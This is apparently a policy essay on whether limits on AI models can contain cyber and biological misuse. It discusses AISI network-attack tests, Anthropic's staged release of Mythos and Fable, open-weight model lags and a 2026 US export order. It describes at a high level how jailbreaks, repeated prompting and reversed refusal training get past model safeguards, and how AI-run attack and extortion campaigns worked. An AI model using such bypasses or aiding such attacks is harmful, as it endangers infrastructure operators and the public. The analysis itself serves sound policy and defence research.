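Police can catch some people who misuse AI. In February 2025 Japanese police arrested three teenagers and said the three had used ChatGPT to help write a program that broke into a mobile operator's systems. Professional criminals are harder to catch. Schneier on Security's *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity* describes an extortion campaign in which AI worked out which data to steal and how much money to demand.

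Hackers who work for a foreign state are usually beyond the reach of the law. In autumn 2025 Anthropic reported an espionage campaign that AI had conducted almost entirely. It blamed a Chinese state-sponsored group and closed the accounts, which is about all a company can do. *The Offensive Frontier* (2026), by the American defence contractor Booz Allen, reports that in August 2026 suspected Chinese state hackers used autonomous tools against several government organisations in another Asian country.

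a16z's own experts concede much of this. Anne Neuberger, a deputy national security adviser under President Biden, is now a general partner at the firm. In a16z's *Cyber Resilience in an AI World*, a podcast recorded when she was an adviser there, she said that some countries shelter the attackers and others shelter the cryptocurrency businesses that handle their money. Attackers can also set up and dismantle their equipment faster than before, which destroys evidence, while the laws for investigating them have hardly changed. She concluded that speed now works against deterrence. Jai Ramaswamy, who prosecuted cybercrime before he joined a16z, added that a formal request for evidence from another country takes months and sometimes years.

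Bigger budgets for prosecutors, which a16z supports, would help against criminals at home and in friendly countries but would do little about a ransomware gang whose government protects it. Capability limits may not stop a hostile state, since it can train its own models, but they could still hinder gangs that rent or download someone else's models.

### Mass-casualty weapons

Andreessen points out that creating a bioweapon is already a crime. Since 1990 it has been a federal offence to develop or possess a biological agent for use as a weapon, so police who learn of a plot in time can use existing law to stop it before an attack. But a lone plotter may leave little evidence for them to find.

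In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), the economist Steven Shavell explained when the threat of a lawsuit is enough to make people careful. The threat works badly when the person responsible could not pay for the harm or would probably escape suit, and in those cases he saw a stronger argument for safety rules that apply beforehand. An engineered epidemic presents both problems, because no one could compensate millions of victims and investigators might never identify the culprit.

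Some attackers also do not care what happens to them, so a harsher sentence would not deter them. In 2025, two Americans who had consulted chatbots about explosives carried out bombings, one outside a hotel in Las Vegas and one at a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, and both died at the scene.

Defences therefore have to stop an attack beforehand or limit its effects. Developers can train models to refuse to help, and can watch for suspicious requests and report them. Suppliers of dangerous materials can check their customers. If these fail, doctors need tests, treatments and vaccines quickly. Most of these measures are compatible with use-based regulation, but refusal limits what a model can do. Neither refusal nor monitoring is reliable when someone runs an open-weight model privately.

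### Whether AI helps defenders more than attackers

Andreessen's second remedy, AI-powered defence, matters most where punishment fails. He gave no argument that defenders would win, but Neuberger offers one on the podcast. Defence is harder than attack because a defender has to secure the whole network, while an attacker needs only one way in. Defence is also still largely manual. She concludes that AI will help defenders more than attackers, because defenders have more work that it could take over.

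a16z makes a stronger claim in its roadmap for Congress. There the firm argues that "AI does not create net-new incremental risk" in cybersecurity, because it enhances the abilities of both attackers and defenders. Yet in the same paragraph it warns that AI allows people with minimal technical skill to carry out sophisticated attacks on critical infrastructure. The two statements are consistent only if defenders gain at least as much as attackers do, and just as soon.

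Helping both attackers and defenders may still change the risk, as an invented example shows. Suppose researchers announce a flaw in some software. Attackers need 20 days to write an exploit, a program that takes advantage of the flaw, and defenders need 30 days to write, test and install a fix. The software is therefore open to attack for 10 days.

| Invented case | Exploit ready | Fix installed | Days of exposure |
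|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | Day 20 | Day 30 | 10 |
| AI speeds up only the exploit | Day 1 | Day 30 | 29 |
| AI also writes the fix, but people take 25 days to test and install it | Day 1 | Day 25 | 24 |
| AI makes both sides ten times faster | Day 2 | Day 3 | 1 |

Once an exploit takes one day, exposure falls below the original 10 days only if fixes take less than 11 days. If AI made both sides ten times faster, everyone would be safer than before, and a16z's claim would be an understatement. The outcome therefore depends on how much of the defender's delay AI can remove.

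According to a16z's own writers, existing law and AI-powered defence can so far do little to contain misuse. *Defense in Depth, Rebuilt for Machine Speed* (Ezra and Zhang, 2026) cites a median of 43 days for organisations to fix a flaw fully, while AI can help turn a published fix into a working exploit within hours. Grid, water and factory controllers often get updates only once a year, and about a quarter of the warnings about industrial equipment in 2025 came with no fix or workaround. These figures measure different things, but that matters little when the gap is between hours and weeks.

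Ezra and Zhang think the gap "won't close by patching harder" and want other protections that work while a flaw remains. In October 2026 two critical flaws in PHP, a language behind much of the web, leaked before a fix was ready. Hosting companies blocked attacks before they reached many of the vulnerable servers. This is a good reply to the invented example, since blocking can end the exposure before a fix arrives, but it protects only the servers that have it, and between 2.6 and 4.4 million installations did not.

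Others at the firm are also more concerned than its roadmap suggests. *Patch or Die* (de la Garza and Lackey, 2026) reports that in October 2026 a16z advised the companies it invests in to consider doubling the share of technology spending that goes to security, and to consider delaying new products until they had fixed every vulnerability. The following month the firm predicted the return of worms, programs that spread by themselves from one vulnerable computer to the next, according to *Andreessen Horowitz sees AI reviving an earlier era of cyberattacks* (EconoTimes, 2026).

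Dave Chismon, a senior technologist at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), disputes Neuberger's reasoning. He argues that an attacker's AI gets a clear signal of success, because the exploit either works or doesn't. Defence often has no such signal, and a mistaken fix can shut down the system it was meant to protect, so someone has to weigh each action and answer for it. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) quotes his conclusion that defenders "simply cannot put AI to work in the same way attackers can".

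Neuberger and Chismon agree that defence is still manual but disagree about why. AI should help defenders enormously if people do the work by hand because nobody has automated it yet, but much of the delay will remain if they do it because mistakes can do serious damage. Good evidence supports the second explanation. In 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. On the a16z podcast, Sam Jones, who runs a company that builds autonomous cyber systems, said that no one would put an off-the-shelf chatbot in charge of a critical security control. Neuberger argues that managers must accept more false alarms, for instance by letting software lock a suspicious account before anyone investigates. That is reasonable for an office worker's account but much riskier for a power station's controls.

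### Evidence from cybersecurity

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests how well models can attack simulated company networks. AISI reported that in April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the institute's attack on a small, weakly defended network, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. The institute then spent five months building Zero Energy, a much harder network with strong security and no deliberately planted way in.

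Two OpenAI models broke into the Zero Energy network the first time AISI tested them. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that the models worked without human help and with their safeguards against cyber misuse switched off. They started with a connection to the network but no passwords, and had to take control of its research systems. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) gives GPT-6.2 Astra's median time as 15.4 hours and its median cost as $168. Its fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50.

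The test had important limits. Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, lists several:

- The network ran automated protection on its computers but had no security team, human or AI, to respond to the attack.
- It was small, had no real users and did not use cloud services, unlike most company networks.
- The institute had turned off one of Windows' protections for technical reasons.
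- A setup error let the models reach internal services more easily than the designers intended.

The result is therefore strong evidence that attacks have become cheap, but weak evidence about whether attackers would beat defenders, because no one was actively defending the network. The low price also helps defenders. Jones and Neuberger want infrastructure companies to attack their own networks continuously, which used to cost too much. At $168 a run, a company with a network this small could do so every week for less than $9,000 a year, though it would still have to fix the weaknesses it found.

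Anthropic's early-access programme for Claude Mythos shows how hard it can be to fix software flaws. In April 2026 Anthropic withheld the model from general release but gave it to selected companies and open-source developers so they could find flaws before attackers did. The model found more than 10,000 serious flaws, according to *Cybersecurity's Bottleneck*. *AI now finds software vulnerabilities faster than they get patched* gives an early count, in which developers had fixed 75 of the 530 high-severity flaws the programme had reported to them, or 14%. A fix took about two weeks on average, longer than the 11 days in the invented example, and users still have to install it afterwards. Several volunteer developers asked Anthropic to slow down.

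Developers have since begun fixing flaws faster. In November Richard Horne, head of the NCSC, said the Linux kernel project, which maintains the core of a widely used operating system, had fixed more than a thousand vulnerabilities in a month. Martin (2026) noted in *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that experts had not yet seen a matching rise in attacks on such flaws. This favours Neuberger's position, since attackers can no longer use a flaw against updated machines if defenders find and fix it first.

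Three weeks later the NCSC reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI. Martin (2026) explains in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that the attackers were exploiting familiar weaknesses with tools they could already get, often with the help of cheap open models. The NCSC found that AI had made attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent. Marginal risk includes the harm from more frequent attacks, even if a16z could fairly say that none of the techniques was new.

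### Biological attacks and defences

The evidence on biology is more mixed and goes out of date quickly. *Virology Capabilities Test* (Götting et al., 2025) posed difficult questions about practical laboratory problems. Expert virologists with internet access averaged 22% on questions in their own specialities, while OpenAI's o3 model scored 44%. This suggests that models can offer advice that used to require an expert, though the test did not measure success in the laboratory.

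In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), Hong and colleagues tested whether AI models help novices do hands-on laboratory work. They randomly assigned 153 novices to use either AI models and the internet or the internet alone during eight weeks of laboratory tasks relevant to making a virus. About 5% of the AI group and 7% of the other group completed the core tasks, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The AI group did somewhat better on most individual tasks. The trial is good evidence that mid-2025 models did not give beginners a virologist's skills, but much weaker evidence about today's models or about people who already have some training.

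Defenders have had one clear success. In a 2025 study in *Science*, Wittmann and colleagues found that AI tools could redesign harmful proteins so that the software DNA suppliers use to check orders often missed them. They worked with the suppliers on an update before publishing, and the improved software caught about 97% of the designs most likely to work. Andreessen and Verdon expect defenders to win this kind of contest. Defenders succeeded here because the researchers gave them the information first, and the update offers no protection when a supplier does not check its orders.

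Once a disease is spreading, defence is far slower. Scientists published the genetic sequence of the Covid-19 virus in January 2020, and Britain authorised the first fully tested vaccine about 11 months later, which was very fast for a vaccine. AI may help design vaccines faster, but companies must still test and manufacture them and get them to billions of people. Neuberger's argument about manual work is weak here, since AI cannot yet do most of that work.

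### a16z's plan for critical infrastructure

On 12 November 2026 a16z published a plan by Neuberger to protect American power, banking and payments, water, communications and hospitals. She argues that the greatest national risk lies in a few hundred operators and shared suppliers whose failure would spread. The chief executives of these companies would commit to:

- taking industrial control systems off the open internet
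- showing that essential operations can run manually for 72 hours
- containing critical weaknesses by an agreed deadline, with a software fix or some other protection

EconoTimes' *Andreessen Horowitz proposes AI cyber defense for critical US operators* (2026) describes a plan in which a White House body would set national targets, company boards would vouch for progress, and regulators would accept the boards' assurances instead of requiring duplicate audits. Larger operators would help smaller ones.

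The 72-hour test is the best part of the plan because it does not assume that defenders will win. A water company that can open its valves by hand will keep supplying water even if attackers take over its computers. But three days may be too short. Neuberger herself recalls that a 2021 attack shut down Colonial Pipeline, which carries fuel along the East Coast, for almost a week. The public also has no clear reason to trust a board's word about its own company's defences.

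The plan would impose requirements on infrastructure operators but no limits on models. Operators would have to prove before any attack that they could withstand one, a kind of duty that a16z rejects for model developers. The firm could reply that operators know their own systems best and that attackers will get capable models anyway. Still, the burden of misuse would fall on hospitals and water companies, while the developers whose models make attacks easier would owe nothing.

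Many of the organisations at risk cannot afford AI-powered defence. Jones said that a water treatment plant may depend on a single IT worker. Neuberger writes in *Introducing Securing America's Infrastructure Foundation* (2026) that the public bodies with the most sensitive data are the least equipped to protect it, and she has started a charity to help them. AI could therefore help defenders on average but leave a rural hospital worse off, because the hospital would face better attackers while its own defences stayed the same.

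### Buterin's case for favouring defence

Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, answered Andreessen's manifesto a month later with *My techno-optimism* (2023). He agrees that technology has done enormous good and that delaying it does harm, and he shares Verdon's fear of concentrated power. But he doubts that the pursuit of profit alone will produce the right technologies. He proposes "d/acc", in which the d stands chiefly for defensive, and which means deliberately speeding up inventions that make it easier to protect than to attack. His examples include cleaner indoor air, faster vaccines and software that can be mathematically proven secure. In a follow-up in 2025 he also supported legal liability and, if that proved too weak, considered a temporary cut in the world's supply of large-scale computing power.

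His doubt has a sound economic basis. A criminal keeps the whole ransom, while a volunteer who fixes a flaw in free software earns nothing for protecting millions of strangers. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, makes this argument in *Operation Patchlight* (2025), warning that the benefits of AI for defence are "not guaranteed". It notes that hospitals take an average of 491 days to install critical security updates on their equipment, and proposes $2.4 billion of direct funding over three years. *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders*, from the think tank CSIS, recommends that Congress fund the weakest sectors and require or strongly encourage thorough security checks.

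Andreessen could accept nearly all of this, since he called for "major efforts" on defence. The difficulty is early access for defenders, which the Institute for Progress also wants for each new generation of models. Defenders get a head start only if the developer keeps the model from everyone else for a while, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos. Withholding a model in this way is a capability limit, even when a company chooses to do it.

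## Whether limits on models can work, and what they cost

Anthropic's early access for defenders was the first step of a staged release, in which a developer gives a new model to a few vetted users and widens access later, usually with added safeguards. *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026) reports that about 200 firms, including Apple and Microsoft, had access to Claude Mythos by early June 2026. On 9 June Anthropic publicly released Fable 5, which has the same underlying model as the restricted Mythos 5 but much stronger safeguards. *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (Axios, 2026) points out that less than three months earlier the company had considered no existing safeguards good enough. Anthropic kept the two tiers in September, when it made Fable 5.1 generally available but reserved Mythos 5.1 for vetted partners,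 according to *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (Axios, 2026).

### The case for a delay

The case for limits depends on the frontier having few enough firms for a rule to reach them all, and on everyone else taking a while to catch up. It does not require keeping a dangerous ability out of circulation forever.

Few firms can build a frontier model because training one takes scarce chips and a lot of money. a16z partly concedes this in *Asserting American Leadership in Open Source AI* (Ramaswamy and Perault, 2026), which asks the government to share computing power that researchers and startups might not be able to afford. In *Open Questions On Open Weights*, on Astral Codex Ten, the blogger Scott Alexander recalls objecting to OpenAI's original plan to be open because he expected algorithms to leak and let anyone become a frontier lab. Progress turned out to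 depend on computing power, so people who download a model can use it but cannot improve on it as a lab could.

Catching up also takes time. The research group Epoch AI estimates that Mythos Preview was around seven months ahead of the trend on tests that mostly measure how well AI can write exploits. By restricting it, Anthropic withheld a capability that criminals could not simply get elsewhere.

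A head start is useful even if it is temporary. Suppose defenders get a model 180 days before attackers get one as good. If an organisation fixes the flaws that the model finds within those 180 days, it is never exposed. If it takes longer, it is exposed for 180 fewer days than it would have been without the head start. An organisation that takes the median 43 days to fix a flaw therefore avoids exposure entirely. A hospital that takes the average 491 days to update its equipment is still exposed for 311 days, but that is more than a third shorter. This assumes that someone finds each flaw and writes the fix on the first day, so the real benefit will be smaller.

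### What is left of the argument against a ban

Staged release doesn't require the armed inspectors Andreessen described in his 2023 argument against a ban, because the model stays on the developer's servers and customers use it over the internet. But his point about the spread of AI still applies, because rivals will reach the same ability. Any staged release therefore works only for a limited time, and a developer that holds back alone may lose customers to one that doesn't.

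Identity checks that are easy to run on 200 known companies are hard to run on the public. A criminal can use a stolen identity, while an honest researcher with no employer may fail the check. Checks and monitoring also reduce users' privacy. Anthropic, for example, keeps Fable customers' data for 30 days to study attempts to get around the safeguards.

Refusals depend on software that makes mistakes. Anthropic writes in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it trains the model to decline dangerous requests and adds classifiers, smaller AI systems that watch each exchange and block anything that looks like harmful hacking. A weaker model answers the blocked request. Anthropic sets the classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless, and calls this a safety margin. A user who finds a jailbreak, a way of prompting the model that gets past the safeguards, will often get answers only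 to requests within that margin. The company thinks nobody can yet make a model fully immune to jailbreaks. It worries most about a universal jailbreak, which would unlock a whole class of harmful behaviour, but at the end of June it knew of none for Fable 5.

The safety margin is better evidence for Andreessen's slippery-slope argument than any he offered. A restriction meant for attackers also stops programmers who want to find flaws in their own code. Lambert and Xu (2026) add in *Banning Open Source AI Would Be A Mistake* that Anthropic reduced its best model's abilities when people used it to improve someone else's model, and they regard this as an abuse of market power. These restrictions come from one company, though, and its customers can switch to another as long as there are good alternatives. Many of the cheapest are open-weight models.

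### Open-weight models and their lag

None of these measures survives the publication of a model's weights. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* explains that a developer can monitor users, run classifiers and ban abusers only while it controls access. Refusal training remains in the published model, but anyone who has the weights can often reverse it easily. When DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, refused some of AISI's hacking tasks, the testers asked again until it complied.

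Andreessen's argument is strongest for open models, because published weights spread like any other file. How long a limit on closed models can delay misuse depends on how far open models trail them. AISI, Epoch AI (in *Open-weight models*) and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) have published estimates of that gap.

| Evaluator and date | Open-weight models | Ability | Months behind the closed frontier |
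|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI, April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Overall | About 8 |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Best since January | Overall | 4 on average |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | Hacking | 4 to 7 |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Hacking | 6 to 7 |

The latest estimate of the gap in hacking is six to seven months. AISI measured six to ten months through most of 2025, so the gap has probably narrowed, although the evaluators use different tests.

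Models released a few months apart can still differ greatly in ability. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (July 2026) described tests of another Chinese model shortly before its developer was due to publish the weights. Kimi K3 completed the simulated network attack that Mythos Preview had been the first to finish in April, but only once in ten attempts. On 41 tasks based on flaws in the Chrome browser's code, it never gained the ability to run arbitrary code, while the best models did so 20 times on average. But a weaker model can still do damage. In October Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned public Firefox security fixes that had not yet reached users into working exploits for about $1,000 each.

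Hedlin (2026) points out in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* that most of the capable open-weight models are Chinese. An American law can bind American developers and the American companies that host or use Chinese models, but not a laboratory in Beijing that posts its weights online. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still help at the right chokepoints. Advanced chips are an obvious candidate, since Chinese developers need them to train the next model.

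Barriers to distillation, the use of one model's outputs to train another, could also lengthen the time Chinese developers take to catch up, without banning any open model, if distillation explains part of their speed. According to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026), Anthropic reported in October that outsiders had tried to distil its models on an industrial scale, and it added technical barriers.

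### The summer dispute over open weights

In their April essay, Ramaswamy and Perault apply "regulate use, not development" to open models, and argue that a developer should not be liable for what strangers do with a published model. They also warn of "bans in disguise". A law that required developers to revoke a licence would rule out open source, because open-source licences are irrevocable. A duty to trace a model's outputs would almost rule it out too. Borrowing a phrase from an AI company's head of public policy, they compare this duty to asking a paper company to monitor what customers write.

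They are right that no developer could perform these duties. But if a developer can do nothing about misuse after publishing a model, it can only act beforehand, which is an argument for testing models before release. The essay relies on a review by the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration for evidence that open models add little marginal risk. The review advised the government to monitor open models but not restrict them. It was finished in 2024, and a16z cited it in the same month that Anthropic withheld Mythos.

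Their argument about China is better. They write that 80% of developers who build with open-source tools use Chinese ones. Lambert and Xu predict that American restrictions would push the rest of the world further toward Chinese tools.

a16z repeated its case in July. It was one of the 25 original signatories of an open letter dated 24 July, NVIDIA's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). Two days later it posted Horowitz, Jaffee and Puccini (2026), in *Ben Horowitz*, a podcast in which its co-founder defended open models as critical for security and competition. OpenAI, Google and Amazon appear among the signatories in Microsoft's later version of the letter (2026), but Anthropic does not. Astral Codex Ten reports that Anthropic supports open models "that don't have dangerous capabilities", which may soon exclude the best ones.

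The signatories concede that open weights carry "real and distinct risks" and that developers cannot control them after release. By signing, a16z endorsed a franker account of misuse than the one in its roadmap. The signatories argue that defenders need models comparable to the attackers', and that a few closed models would be single points of failure. Hugging Face, which hosts open models, for example used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a breach. In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, the critic Papadatos replies that a ransomware gang can change tactics in a week but a hospital cannot. Both points are sound, because Hugging Face employs people who can use an open model in an emergency and most hospitals do not.

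### The export order of June 2026

The most drastic limit so far came from an administration that had promised to leave AI alone. On 12 June, three days after Fable 5 launched, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

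The government acted after learning of a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way to prompt Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic then tried the same tasks on other models. Several weaker ones found the same flaws, and every model it tested, including the open-weight Kimi K2.7, could write the exploit code. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but if the result is right, the order fails a16z's test of marginal risk, because attackers could get the same help from a model they can download for free.

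Defenders lost access along with everyone else. On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to selected institutions. Bove (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that these were more than 100 companies and federal agencies, all American. Defenders in allied countries had to wait. The European Union had secured an offer of access in early June after weeks of negotiation but lost it within days, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). OpenAI also limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

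The Commerce Department lifted the order on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day with a new classifier. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also stops more coding requests that are harmless. The company also agreed to work with the government on future releases and to report malicious activity.

Almost nobody outside the government defended how it had acted. In *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026), Dean Ball, a former adviser to the administration, called the order "cartoonish" because the same administration favoured selling advanced AI chips to China. The security researcher Peter Girnus blamed Anthropic for describing its product as a munition, because a government had come to believe it. Techdirt's *VC Bros Claimed They Backed Trump To Protect AI* (2026) mocked Andreessen and Horowitz, who had supported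 Trump in 2024 after he assured them over dinner that he would lift restrictions on AI.

The sharper disagreement was about the remedy. Rinehart (2026), in *The Mythos Moment and the Reordering of AI Governance*, complains of an "ad hoc licensing regime" whose standards officials devise in secret. Accelerationists can fairly say they predicted this. But Anthropic, in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), objected to the order while supporting a power to block unsafe releases under a clear and transparent law. Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun* had drawn a similar lesson in the spring, when the White House asked Anthropic not to widen access to Mythos but had no legal authority to insist.

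The evidence favours Anthropic's reading. Congress had passed no licensing law for AI models, but officials still used powers meant for exports to control a release. A statute that set thresholds and required officials to give reasons would have made this order harder to issue. Such a statute would also make intervention routine, which Verdon and a16z could reasonably dislike, but they can no longer assume that the government won't intervene without one.

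### Setting the months against the costs

Under the order, the public went without Fable 5 for 19 days, about a tenth of the six or seven months by which open models trail. A limit helps defenders only if they keep the model while attackers wait. This order shut out both, so it used up time that a limit is supposed to provide.

Staged release avoids that waste but concentrates power. Anthropic decided whom to protect first, and its list included Google, Cisco, Nvidia, Apple and Microsoft. Large firms became safer before their small rivals did, which is the kind of advantage that Andreessen and Verdon both resent. But the advantage lasts only months, and public rules about who qualifies for early access would reduce it.

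People would lose far more under a ban on open weights. Alexander compares people who own their AI to free farmers, and people who rent it from a few companies to serfs. Ramaswamy and Perault cite research that switching from closed to open models would have saved consumers $25 billion in 2025. An American ban would also do little to prevent hacking, because the leading open models are Chinese and already public. a16z has the better argument on such a ban, but a much weaker one against requiring staged release for the strongest closed models, because a delay of a few months is useful and most customers lose little.

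Biology is harder to judge. AISI warns that its figures cover only hacking. A six-month delay would not be long enough to develop and distribute a vaccine. Keeping dangerous knowledge out of a published model matters more when one successful attack could kill thousands. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 blocks fewer sensitive biological questions than the American models CAISI compared it with.

Alexander would nevertheless wait. He expects AI to make bioterrorists twice as effective before it makes them a thousand times as effective. Most bioterrorists have killed nobody, so he thinks a small attack will probably come first and frighten governments into acting. He admits that such attacks are rare and AI improves fast, so the small one might never come. A government that bans open weights after the first attack also has no way to take back the copies people have already downloaded.
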